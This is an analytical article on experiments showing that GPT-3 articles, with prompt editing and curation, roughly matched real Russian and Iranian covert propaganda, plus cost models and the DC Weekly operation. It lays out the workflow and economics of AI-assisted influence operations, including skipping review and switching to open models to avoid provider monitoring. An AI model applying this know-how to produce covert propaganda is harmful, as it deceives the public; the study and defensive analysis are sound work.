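# Michael Tomz and co-authors on human-machine teaming in AI-generated propaganda

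## The experiment and its baseline result

In human-machine teaming for propaganda, a language model drafts the text and a person shapes its input, checks its output, or both. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found that a little human help made articles by a 2020 OpenAI model as persuasive to American readers as real covert propaganda from Russia and Iran. One arrangement made the articles more persuasive than the real propaganda.

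Michael Tomz, the last of the paper's five listed authors, chairs Stanford's political science department. The university lists his fields as international relations, American politics, comparative politics and statistical methods. Josh Goldstein, who led the research, works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The other three came from the Stanford Internet Observatory: Shelby Grossman, a research scholar; Alex Stamos, its former director; and Jason Chao, a master's student in computer science.

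Covert propaganda is persuasive material whose makers, here a state or its allies, hide their role from the reader. It is usually part of an influence operation, an organised effort to shape opinion or debate that also includes fake accounts, websites and distribution. As OpenAI explains in a summary of work on the subject, researchers evaluate these operations by looking at the actors, their behaviour and the content, but this experiment covers only the content.

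The model was the davinci version of GPT-3. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text it is given, called the prompt. People steered davinci largely by putting a few examples of one kind of writing in the prompt, after which the model tended to produce another of the same kind. Researchers call this few-shot prompting.

The idea of pairing a person with a language model to write propaganda goes back to CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021). CSET's researchers had early access to GPT-3 and tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, from writing short variations on a theme, which it did with little help, to rewriting news stories with a new slant. To try to change people's minds, they used what they called a human-machine team, in which GPT-3 wrote short messages about the withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions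 on China, and humans selected among them. After survey respondents read five such messages, the percentage opposed to the China sanctions doubled. CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the humans in a disinformation operation but would help them write passable material at a much larger scale. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the researchers thought no existing autonomous system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization behind the 2016 campaign against the United States.

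A doubling is hard to interpret without knowing how a human propagandist's text would have affected the same readers. Goldstein and colleagues knew of no earlier study that compared the persuasiveness of AI propaganda with that of real propaganda written by people.

### How the experiment worked

The team started with six English-language articles, between 151 and 308 words long. Journalists or researchers had exposed all six as part of covert, probably state-aligned campaigns originating in Iran or Russia. Articles were a harder test for GPT-3 than tweets would have been, because language models typically performed worse as texts grew longer.

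For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating the original article's main point, to set the topic, and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects, to set the style and structure. They generated three articles per topic, eighteen in all, so that the result would not depend on one unusually good or bad article. They filtered only for length, discarding articles under 686 or over 1,936 characters to keep GPT-3's articles within about 10% of the shortest and longest human ones. At this stage they did not screen for quality, or even check whether an article made its point.

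To measure persuasion, the researchers summarized each of the six original articles in a thesis statement, a single sentence stating what they thought the propagandist wanted readers to believe. The three about Syria are that the United States faked reports of chemical weapons use to justify attacking an air base, that Western sanctions have caused a shortage of medical supplies, and that the United States carried out attacks to gain control of an oil-rich region. The other three are that most American drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, that sanctions on Iran and Russia have helped Washington control European businesses and governments, and that Saudi Arabia committed to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Several of these claims are false or debatable. The researchers acknowledge that it was sometimes difficult to choose one main point because some articles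 made several.

The survey ran in December 2021 through Lucid, a company that recruits online respondents to match the population on geography and demographics. The team turned away people who failed attention checks and dropped anyone who finished in under three minutes, which left 8,221 US adults. Each respondent first rated four of the six thesis statements, drawn at random, without reading an article on those topics. They then read articles on the two remaining topics, one about Syria and one not, and rated the matching statements. Some of the articles were originals and some came from GPT-3. The study collected about 33,000 ratings without an article, which served as the control, and about 16,000 after one.

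The main measure is percent agreement, the share of respondents who agree or strongly agree with a thesis statement. The team also averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and found much the same patterns. The averages weight each topic equally and each GPT-3 article equally. After the survey, the researchers told respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain falsehoods.

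### Results before any human help

Among respondents who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the thesis statement, compared with 47.4% of those who read real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article. Real propaganda thus raised agreement by 23 percentage points and GPT-3 articles raised it by 19.1, about 83% as much. Human involvement in producing the GPT-3 articles was limited to assembling the prompt and checking the length.

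The 3.9-point gap came from a few weak drafts rather than a uniform weakness in GPT-3's prose. On most topics, each GPT-3 article did about as well as the original. Three articles, one about Syrian oil and two about the border wall, did significantly worse on both measures, and they and a few other weak drafts pulled the average down. A propagandist can deal with occasional bad drafts by having a person read them all and discard the bad ones, which led Tomz and his co-authors to test what human selection would add.

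Goldstein and colleagues also split the sample by demographics, partisanship and ideology, news consumption and time spent on social media, among other things, and found no substantial differences in the effects of either the originals or GPT-3's versions. They take this to mean that AI propaganda could work on a wide range of groups. The choice of topics may also help explain the result. Few Americans probably had a partisan position on the supply of medicines in Syria, and the groups might well have responded differently on a subject where partisans already disagreed.

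### What "persuasive" means here

Reading an article of 300 words or less nearly doubled agreement with a contested claim, which would be alarming if that agreement were ordinary belief. Tom Stafford, who writes the newsletter *Reasonable People*, doubts that it is. His review, which borrows the paper's title, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, finds no fault with how the study was conducted. He praises the preregistered analysis plan and the open data, and is 90% confident that he would get the same result by repeating the study, though he dismisses the comparison in which the best AI articles beat the originals. He objects to the inference from agreement to belief. People in the control condition read nothing, while the others read an article asserting a claim and were then asked whether they agreed with it. A respondent with no stake in the answer might reason, in Stafford's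 words, "You just told me that X is the case", and tick "agree".

Such a respondent could be answering this way for two reasons. One is a wish to please the researchers, which social scientists call a demand effect. The evidence suggests this effect is not large. *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019) reports replications of five political science designs with more than 12,000 online participants, some of whom were told what the experimenters hoped to find. This information did not change the results, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently shift their answers. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the wider evidence and also conclude that the impact is probably limited.

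The other possibility is that the respondent knows nothing about the subject, has just read one account of it, and provisionally accepts it. None of the work on demand effects rules this out. This is arguably a real change of opinion, and perhaps a good deal of propaganda about faraway places works this way. But the opinion is thin, and Stafford's second complaint applies here, because the survey recorded professed agreement on a five-point scale from online panellists clicking through screens, moments after they had read the text. The study has no data on whether they would bet on the claim or change a vote over it, or on whether the agreement lasted a week. A later follow-up would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the researchers had by then told everyone that the articles were propaganda.

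Later experiments suggest how fast such effects fade, though they tested conversations with a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up with participants five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while that of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. They argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain if people were merely saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. This also counts a little against the echoing objection. If GPT-3's 19.1-point effect faded at those rates, seven or eight points would be left after a month and fewer than three by the later date. This estimate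 is a guess and probably too high, since there is no obvious reason why a short article should stay with people better than a conversation.

The choice of topics also matters. Goldstein, the lead author, pointed out in an interview for *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that the experiment used foreign policy issues on which people may know little and have no settled view. He expected AI propaganda to move opinion less on questions such as which candidate to choose in a two-party system. A larger experiment on more familiar topics fits that expectation. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed 25,982 US adults either a single message of 150 to 250 words or no message, on ten domestic and foreign policy questions such as immigration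 and healthcare. A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by about 5.8 points. This figure isn't directly comparable with the propaganda experiment's 19.1, since 5.8 is a shift in average attitude and 19.1 is a change in the share of people who agree, but it seems safe to say that the propaganda experiment used topics on which opinions were unusually easy to move.

The authors think their figures understate how persuasive AI-generated propaganda could be. In their Stanford policy brief, also called *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), they note that each respondent read only one article on a topic, whereas a propagandist could use AI to publish a vast number that present the same narrative in different words and so seem to come from separate people or outlets. This is plausible, since psychologists have long known that repetition makes a claim seem truer, but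 the experiment did not test it. The survey also made propaganda look more effective in one respect, because it showed the article to people who had agreed to read it. Goldstein told Hanks (2024), in *AI Propaganda is Dangerously Persuasive and Could Be Used in Covert Operations*, that realistic text on a news website that nobody visits has limited impact.

In response to the worry about small effects, Tomz told Stanford HAI that elections and many other issues are often decided on the margins. This is true, but the effect on an election also depends on how many people the propaganda reaches. If a tenth of the measured effect lasts, about 1.9 points, and one voter in twenty reads the article, agreement with its claim rises by about a tenth of a point across the whole electorate. The claims are about topics such as Syria or drones, and agreeing with one may not change how someone votes.

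All of these arguments are about the absolute size of the effect. They weaken the comparison between AI and human text much less, because both kinds of article went through the same survey, on the same topics, with the same sort of reader. If 10 points of each gain were mere echo, the originals' gain would drop to 13 points and GPT-3's to 9.1. The gap would still be 3.9 points, although GPT-3 would achieve 70% of the human effect instead of 83%. The comparison loses some of its meaning if nearly all the agreement is echo. Near-parity would then show only that GPT-3 can state a given claim about as clearly as a Russian or Iranian propagandist, and part of the remaining gap would reflect drafts that strayed from the claim and gave readers nothing to repeat.

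Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge a more direct threat to the comparison, which comes from the thesis statements. They decided what each original's main point was, gave GPT-3 the passage that made it, and scored both texts on that point. If they misread an original, GPT-3 had an advantage, because it was given a point that the human author wasn't trying to make. As a check, they asked respondents whether each article seemed trustworthy, whether its purpose was to report facts or to push a view, whether it was well written, and whether its author's first language was English. GPT-3 did as well as the originals or better on all four questions. This is reassuring about the prose, but it cannot show whether an original that made two points also persuaded readers of the one that the survey didn't measure.

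The human standard was also not very high. Only 38.7% of respondents found the originals trustworthy and 52.4% thought them well written, and the texts contained typos and grammatical errors. They also came from operations that had been detected, which may not have been the most skilful ones. Matching them is a weaker achievement than matching a good professional writer. Still, studies with other benchmarks have also found rough parity between single AI and human texts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiment, none of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than messages by human researchers, and several were about level with them. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference between models and people.

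## What prompt editing and curation added

Without human help, GPT-3's articles were 3.9 points less persuasive than the real propaganda, largely because of a few weak drafts. Goldstein and colleagues then tested two kinds of help that a propagandist might use. One was prompt editing, in which a fluent English speaker improves the text given to the model. The other was curation, which took two forms: discarding articles that missed the point, and keeping only the most persuasive of three. Neither kind of help involved rewriting GPT-3's articles.

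The last column of the table divides each gain over the control by the 23-point gain from real propaganda.

| What respondents read | Percent agreement | Gain over control (points) | Share of real propaganda's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article (control) | 24.4% | – | – |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, without the 2 off-point articles | 45.6% | 21.2 | 92% |
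| GPT-3 with an edited prompt, all articles | 46.4% | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3 with an edited prompt, best of three per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 | 123% |

### Discarding articles and editing the prompt

For the simpler form of curation, a person read all 18 articles and checked whether the title or the body made the claim in the thesis statement. Two articles did not. Without them, agreement rose from 43.5% to 45.6%.

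For two articles out of 18 to pull the average down by 2.1 points, agreement among their readers must have been about 19 points lower than for the other articles. That gap is nearly as large as GPT-3's usual effect, so people who read those two probably agreed about as often as people who had read nothing, as one would expect if an article never makes the claim.

Three GPT-3 articles had persuaded significantly fewer people than the originals, but the check removed only two articles, so at least one of the three was less persuasive even though it made its point. In their 2024 policy brief, Goldstein and colleagues attribute GPT-3's deficit to the two off-point articles, but removing them cut it only by about half, from 3.9 points to 1.8.

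Prompt editing took more skill. Errors in the original propaganda suggested that its writers might not be native speakers, so the researchers tested what would happen if a fluent speaker prepared the prompt. They replaced the excerpt from the original article with their own thesis statement and cleaned up the three example articles, expecting better-written examples to produce better output. Before any were discarded, the articles from the new prompt averaged 46.4%, 2.9 points higher than those from the old one.

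The researchers made both changes at once, so it is impossible to tell which one helped. GPT-3 was now given the thesis statement, the exact sentence that respondents would rate, so some of the 2.9 points may come from articles that stuck more closely to the wording of the question. Using the thesis statement also adds to GPT-3's advantage on any topic where the researchers misread the original.

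Prompt editing and curation also require different language skills. In ISPR's *Study* (2024), a repost of a news article, Goldstein points out that a propagandist with a language model does not need to be fluent in the audience's language. The unedited prompt's results support this, since text copied from existing propaganda was enough for 83% of the human effect. Getting to 92% took someone who could read English well enough to judge whether an article made its point, while the 96% figure came from people who could also write English well.

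### Why "as persuasive" does not mean equal

After either prompt editing or curation, the remaining gap in persuasiveness between GPT-3's articles and the real propaganda was not statistically significant, meaning that chance in who read which article could easily have produced it. Goldstein and colleagues therefore say the articles were as persuasive as the originals. But a non-significant result doesn't show that the two were equally persuasive, since a small enough survey would find no significant difference between almost any two texts.

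A rough calculation shows how large a difference this survey could have missed. The 8,221 respondents read two articles each, for a total of 16,442 readings. There were 42 articles (six originals and 18 from each version of the prompt), or 48 if the survey also included edited versions of the originals. If the readings were evenly split, each article had between 340 and 390 readers. The standard error of one article's score, meaning the typical error from random sampling, is then about 2.6 points. Averaging over many articles reduces this, and the difference between the originals and a full set of GPT-3 articles has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

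With the edited prompt, GPT-3 was 1 point behind, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4 points worse to 1.4 points better. With the off-point articles removed, the range is from about 4.3 points worse to half a point better, which includes GPT-3's 3.9-point deficit before any curation.

To show that two texts are equally persuasive, researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole plausible range of differences lies within that limit. GPT-3 with an edited prompt would pass if the limit were 5 points and fail if it were 2. Researchers can also calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit the hypothesis of no difference with how well they fit the alternative. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports Bayes factors comparing messages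 by GPT-3 models with messages by amateur writers recruited online. For both a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban, the data were more than 20 times as likely under the hypothesis of no difference as under the alternative. This is positive evidence of parity, although only with amateur writers.

These ranges also leave out some uncertainty, because the standard errors in the propaganda experiment account for chance in who took the survey but not in which 18 articles GPT-3 produced. Each off-point article lowered the average by about a point, so if the unedited prompt had produced one such article instead of two, the advantage of prompt editing would have shrunk from 2.9 points to about 1.9. It is believable that editing the prompt helps, since a clearer instruction should produce fewer off-point articles, but the size of the advantage could easily have been different in another batch.

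Still, the practical conclusion holds even if machine-written propaganda is slightly less effective, because a propagandist who can get 92% or 96% of the usual effect from a machine is unlikely to care about the difference.

### The best of three

The claim that GPT-3 did better than the real propaganda is based on the 52.7% in the last row of the table. To get this figure, Goldstein and colleagues took the three edited-prompt articles on each topic, kept the one that the most respondents had agreed with, and averaged the results across the six topics. This average was 5.3 points higher than the one for the original propaganda.

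Stafford thinks this comparison is meaningless because the category of best-performing articles "smuggles in the answer". If the articles vary at all, discarding the lower scorers must raise the average. The researchers also used the same survey answers to choose the best-performing articles and to score them.

Choosing this way inflates the result even if the articles are equally good. Suppose that 46.4% of potential readers would agree after reading any of the three articles on a topic. By sampling luck, the three might score 44%, 46% and 49%, and whoever keeps the top scorer will report 49%. This problem is known as the optimizer's curse. In an illustration by Smith and Winkler (2006), reproduced on the EA Forum's page about it, the highest of three equally good options is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With a standard error of 2.6 points, the overestimate is about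 2.2 points.

Luck explains some of the 5.3-point lead but probably not all of it. On average, luck could add at most about 2.2 points, because the error in the winner's score cannot be larger than the largest of the three errors. That leaves a lead of at least about 3 points. The winners also scored 6.3 points above the average for the edited prompt, nearly three times what luck alone would produce, so some articles must have been more persuasive than others. When articles differ a lot, the most persuasive one usually wins and its score is less inflated, so the true inflation here may be closer to one point than two.

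So Stafford is right that the procedure guarantees a rise, but the size of the rise still carries information.

The uncertainty is greater than it looks, though. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that picking the best candidate invalidates the standard measures of uncertainty. Even by those measures, the lead has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a corrected lead of 3 points would be only just distinguishable from zero.

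Researchers could settle the matter by showing the six winners and the six originals to new respondents. If the reasoning above is right, the winners would score between 50% and 52%, still ahead of the originals. If the whole lead was luck, they would fall to about 47%. A survey of the same size devoted to those twelve articles could measure the lead to within about 1.5 points either way.

An easier check is also possible because Tomz and co-authors have published their data. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares ways of correcting a winner's score. One is cross-fitting, which picks the winner using some of the respondents, scores it using the others, then swaps the groups and averages the results. In the paper's simulations, cross-fitting works best when the options are similar, while the uncorrected score works best when they differ greatly.

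Messages that do well in one test sometimes fail when researchers test them again. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of experiments from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several messages beat a control message in pretests, but none of the four tested further consistently beat a standard public health message. One that had seemed to work showed no significant effect about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions. The researchers thought the earlier result might have been a false positive, or that people's views of the pandemic might have hardened in the meantime.

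Retesting the propaganda would still leave the comparison unfair, because GPT-3 had three attempts at each topic and the human propagandists had one. An editor had presumably approved the originals, but nobody had picked them for their effect on American survey respondents. If the human authors' drafts varied as much as GPT-3's, the best of three would have scored about 53.7%, again a point ahead of GPT-3. Hackenburg and colleagues addressed this problem in their later chatbot experiment by also selecting the most persuasive members of the human crowd.

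### Could a propagandist pick the winners?

Goldstein and colleagues answer part of the objection in the paper by noting that propagandists might curate the articles themselves or crowdsource the choice. This is a good defence of the comparison as a model of what an operation could do. Real propagandists don't have to give human and machine writers the same number of attempts, and a language model can produce extra drafts far more easily than a person. But the defence works only if propagandists can tell which draft is best, and the two methods are not equally good at this.

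People can tell when an article fails to make its intended point, but they seem to be poor at predicting which of several competent articles will persuade more people. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues and asked 1,524 political practitioners and more than 21,000 laypeople to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance, and highly experienced practitioners did no better than the rest.

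Bai and colleagues directly tested whether having people choose among AI-written messages makes them more persuasive. In their first study, 300 people each read five GPT-3 messages in favour of a smoking ban and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade. New participants then read the chosen messages, so luck in an earlier survey could not inflate the scores. They did the same for an assault weapons ban. Across the two studies, the chosen messages moved opinion 0.94 points further on a 101-point scale than messages nobody had picked, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.88.

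This is a small number, but the unpicked messages had moved opinion by only 3.6 points in the first study and 1.8 in the second. Taken at face value, human choice added about a third to the effect. In the propaganda experiment, keeping the best of three raised the gain from 22 points to 28.3, an increase of 29%. The similarity may well be a coincidence, since the interval just includes zero and Bai's participants chose from five messages instead of three. Still, it suggests that selecting messages by judgement could make them more persuasive, even if people are generally bad at predicting persuasion.

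Measuring the effect on readers is more reliable than asking for opinions, and American campaigns already do it. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 ads that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The ads' true effects typically varied by about half the size of the average effect, and common theories about what makes an ad persuasive explained very little of this variation. In simulations, using experiments to find the better ads was worth more than 10% of a campaign's media budget.

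"Crowdsourcing" could therefore mean two different things. A propagandist who asks a crowd which article looks best should expect a modest improvement at most. Testing articles in a survey like the one in the paper could find better ones, but would take the effort of running it.

### How the finding has been worded

Stafford adds that Goldstein and colleagues make little of the best-of-three comparison and that their main claims do not depend on it. This is a fair description of the abstract, which says only that human help made GPT-3 "under certain conditions, as persuasive as the original propaganda". In the conclusion, however, they call the articles from human-machine teaming "as or more persuasive", and the word "more" depends entirely on the best-of-three result.

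In a policy brief published seven months later, Goldstein and colleagues list "just as persuasive or even more persuasive" among their key takeaways. They explain that one strategy was to select the most persuasive of the three articles on each topic. They don't mention that they used the same survey respondents' answers to select those articles and to score them, which a policymaker would need to know to judge the word "more".

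Descriptions of GPT-3's unaided work vary too. According to CSET's summary, readers of GPT-3's propaganda were "nearly as persuaded" as readers of real propaganda, which matches the paper. In the article that ISPR reposted, Goldstein drops the "nearly" and says language models can generate text as persuasive as real covert propaganda. That is defensible as a claim about what the model can do, since most of the individual GPT-3 articles were as persuasive as the originals, but on average they were less persuasive.

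The largest departure from the paper is in Stanford HAI's interview with Tomz. It opens with the claim that, "with a bit of prodding", AI propaganda is more effective than propaganda written by humans. Tomz then describes two steps, editing the prompt and discarding articles that failed to make the intended point. According to the interview, nearly 53% of people agreed when both steps were used. In the paper, that figure comes from editing the prompt and keeping the best of three. A reader of the interview would conclude that a propagandist can outdo human-written propaganda by weeding out obvious failures, but that step alone brought GPT-3 to 45.6%, slightly below the human-written propaganda.

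## What the finding implies about cost and scale

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that if a 2020 language model with a little human help can match real propaganda, propaganda should become cheaper to produce. In their policy brief, they describe the cost as "significantly lower". They argue that even propagandists who aren't fluent in the audience's language could cheaply produce many differently worded articles, which would be harder to detect. The propagandists could then spend the time and money they save on fake accounts and "news" websites that hide their links to a state.

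This is plausible, but the experiment measured persuasion, not time or money. A propagandist who has to read twenty bad drafts to find a good one might be better off writing the article without AI.

### When teaming is cheaper

The missing economics come from CSET, where Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing short social media posts. In one, paid staff write every post. In the other, a model drafts the posts and a person approves or rejects each one, perhaps after a light edit. The comparison uses five quantities:

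- w is the hourly wage.
- L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour.
- α is how many times faster a person can generate and review a model's output than write a post.
- IC is the inference cost, the price of running the model to produce one output.
- p is the usable share, the fraction of outputs that the reviewer would accept for the campaign.

A human-written post costs w/L. Reviewing one output costs w/(αL) in wages, and producing it costs another IC. Since only a fraction p of the outputs are usable, the team has to process 1/p of them, on average, for every post it publishes. Teaming is therefore cheaper when

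(w/(αL) + IC)/p < w/L

Running a model costs so little compared with wages that teaming saves money roughly when p > 1/α, where p is the share of outputs that are usable and α is the number of outputs a person can review in the time it takes to write one post. If a person can review six, teaming saves money once slightly more than one output in six is usable.

Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to estimate that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. On average, a human-written post cost $0.44 and a model output about $0.01. Nobody had measured α for propaganda, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers using AI to complete code. Musser then ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

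On average, teaming broke even when about 25% of outputs were usable, with 95% of the results between 12% and 51%. When 75% were usable, it cut the cost of content by about 67%. That would save about $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Nearly all the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from α, the number with the weakest evidence. But even at the pessimistic end of the range, only about half the outputs need to be usable to break even. This is why CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, Musser's plain-language summary, calls it "all but certain" that a well-run team would save money on content.

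### A worked example

The table applies Musser's average costs to two measures of how many articles in the propaganda experiment were usable: 16 of 18 made their point, and the researchers kept one in three as the most persuasive.

| How the team works | Cost per post if review is 6 times faster than writing | Cost per post if review is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 16 of 18 outputs | $0.09 | $0.26 |
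| Keeps 1 of 3 outputs | $0.25 | $0.69 |
| Writes every post by hand | $0.44 | $0.44 |

The first figure starts with the cost of reviewing an output, which is $0.44 divided by 6, or about 7.3 cents. Adding a cent for the model makes 8.3 cents, and dividing by 16/18 gives 9.4 cents per usable post.

Human-machine teaming costs less than writing by hand in three of the four cases. The exception is when review is only twice as fast as writing and the propagandist keeps one output in three. Even the $0.69 estimate may be too low, since a propagandist who wants the most persuasive of the three outputs may have to pay for a survey to find it.

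These figures are illustrative and don't estimate what a propaganda article costs. Musser modelled short posts, and a 300-word article takes far longer to write than a post but only a minute or two to read, so α could be higher for articles and the savings larger. But Musser warns that a model good enough for posts may struggle with longer texts, which would lower p. The 16 of 18 figure is also generous, since a real propagandist might reject some of the 16 for clumsy writing or obvious errors.

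Musser's prices and models date from 2023. Cheaper models would change the result very little, because most of the cost is human time. A free model would have lowered the cost from 9 cents to 8. A better model could save more by producing fewer outputs that the reviewer has to reject.

Dropping the reviewer would bring the largest remaining saving. An unchecked output costs one cent, so a propagandist could publish about nine for the price of one checked post. In the experiment, checking raised GPT-3's effect only from 83% to 92% of the effect of real propaganda. For a propagandist who mainly wants volume, checking looks like poor value, unless unchecked text exposes the operation.

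### DC Weekly

A real operation seems to have made roughly this choice. DC Weekly, a website that posed as a Washington news outlet, was part of a Russian influence operation. In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) report that the site used an off-the-shelf design and listed 17 journalists, none of whom appeared to be real. It mixed ordinary news with invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine.

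In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the site to study what happened when a working operation adopted AI. Before 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From that date, they used GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' stories. The researchers analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023 and found that daily output after the switch was 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

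The articles also covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that describes each article as a mixture of 28 topics, then calculated the mixture's entropy, which is higher when an article is spread more evenly across topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more subjects. The change in sources is more direct evidence of broader coverage. After the switch, the operators drew on Fox News and various Russian state outlets, and no longer had to find English articles that already had the slant they wanted.

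None of this made the articles noticeably less effective. In a survey of 880 American adults, the researchers compared ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch with ten from after. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The earlier articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods. This does not prove the two sets were equally persuasive, especially with only twenty articles on one subject. The earlier articles came mostly from established partisan outlets, so the GPT-3 articles came close to matching the persuasiveness of work by professional writers of slanted news.

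It is harder to say how much of the extra output was due to AI. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time. A larger budget could have paid for both the AI tools and more staff. They also don't know what the operation spent.

Musser's calculation does not explain the increase either. It compares AI with human writing, but hardly anyone at DC Weekly was writing, and copying an article is cheaper than both. More likely, the operators had been short of suitable material. A few hyperpartisan sites publish only so many articles a day, whereas a model that can change an article's slant makes almost any news story usable. The operators also had the model score candidate stories for importance, which may have saved them time choosing.

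People seem to have checked the articles only lightly. A few published articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions, including one about taking a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. One article from the first day included a statement that GPT-3 had generated it. Anyone who read these articles before publication would presumably have removed such lines. Researchers later used them to date the switch and work out what the operators wanted.

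### Is writing the bottleneck?

Saving money on text matters little if text was only a small part of the cost of propaganda. In his review of the propaganda experiment, Stafford doubts that the effort of writing low-quality text is what limits propaganda's effectiveness. He expects the harm from AI to come instead from false identities, communities and narratives.

Musser models only the cost of content and notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing what they post. If writing makes up a fifth of an operation's budget, for example, cutting its cost by 67% reduces the total by only 13%.

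One story that DC Weekly carried shows that writing can be a small part of the work of propaganda. In October 2023, a false claim spread that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. It began with a video of a woman posing as a former Cartier employee. Linvill and Warren traced the story through several African news sites, one of which listed it alongside sponsored content, to more than three dozen Russian outlets. An apparently fake account on X also pushed it in replies to right-leaning influencers, one of whom then shared it in a thread that drew nearly 750,000 views. Linvill and Warren judge that producing the lie was much easier than making it seem to spread naturally.

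Reaching people was also the main expense when Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots rather than articles in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements to get 55 people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Running the model accounted for about $0.05 of the $3.68 total cost per conversation. They estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for conventional video advertising. This comparison favours the chatbot, because they assumed it would work as well in the real world as in their survey, while video would keep only 1% of its effect. The median expert they consulted expected video to keep 14%, which would cut its cost to about $7 per voter.

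Fake accounts can be very cheap, however. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that the text-message verification needed to register one cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. By Musser's figures, registering an American account costs less than having a person write one post. Maintaining accounts and attracting real people's attention presumably cost more. The Cambridge researchers also cite a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments, or roughly five cents each. At that price, some propagandists could save little by using AI, though the comments may have been crude.

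If readers are the scarce resource, human help becomes more valuable. Suppose a propagandist pays $50 to show a text to 1,000 people, the price that Chen and colleagues used for video advertisements. The cost of the text, whether $0.44 or $0.09, is small by comparison, and so is another 8 cents for checking it. Discarding the off-point articles raised GPT-3's persuasive effect by 11% in the experiment, and an 11% improvement on a $50 purchase is worth far more than 8 cents. Checking therefore makes much more sense for text that a propagandist pays to distribute than for filler.

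Most of DC Weekly's AI articles were probably filler. Wack and colleagues think they served mainly to make the site look like a busy news outlet, so that the planted stories seemed more credible. Stafford is probably right that writing effort isn't what limits persuasion. But cheap text also makes it easier to run a convincing false news outlet, which is close to the kind of harm he expects. Goldstein and colleagues predicted that AI would free up money for infrastructure, but in this case it did more to help build the infrastructure itself.

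### What follows for defenders

Goldstein and colleagues argue that if AI increases the supply of propaganda, it becomes more important to detect the fake accounts and other infrastructure that deliver it. This kind of detection works whether a person or a model wrote the text. For example, Linvill and Warren connected the site DC Weekly to a former American police officer who had fled to Russia. Their evidence was a shared internet address, a security certificate and an old domain registration record, which better prose would not have hidden.

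Methods that rely on repeated text became less useful once the operators were using GPT-3. Searches for snippets of an article found no matches, though Wack and colleagues could still often identify the source because both versions used the same images and appeared on the same day. Detecting infrastructure also has limits because operators can replace it. After DC Weekly was exposed, the campaign quickly set up several very similar sites.

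Governments could also make fake accounts more expensive. Verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, about 19 times the American price. University of Cambridge researchers attribute this to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification, and they suggest regulating SIM cards elsewhere. But a Facebook account registered in one country can post about another country's elections, so strict rules in one place may send buyers somewhere else.

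AI companies can monitor their models and cut off propagandists, but Musser found that this has limited effect when other models are available. If 75% of a company model's outputs are usable and the only alternative is human writers, a propagandist would give up on the model if the company caught at least 4% of outputs. If an open model with 70% usable outputs is available, the propagandist can switch to it, and monitoring adds at most about $740,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign.

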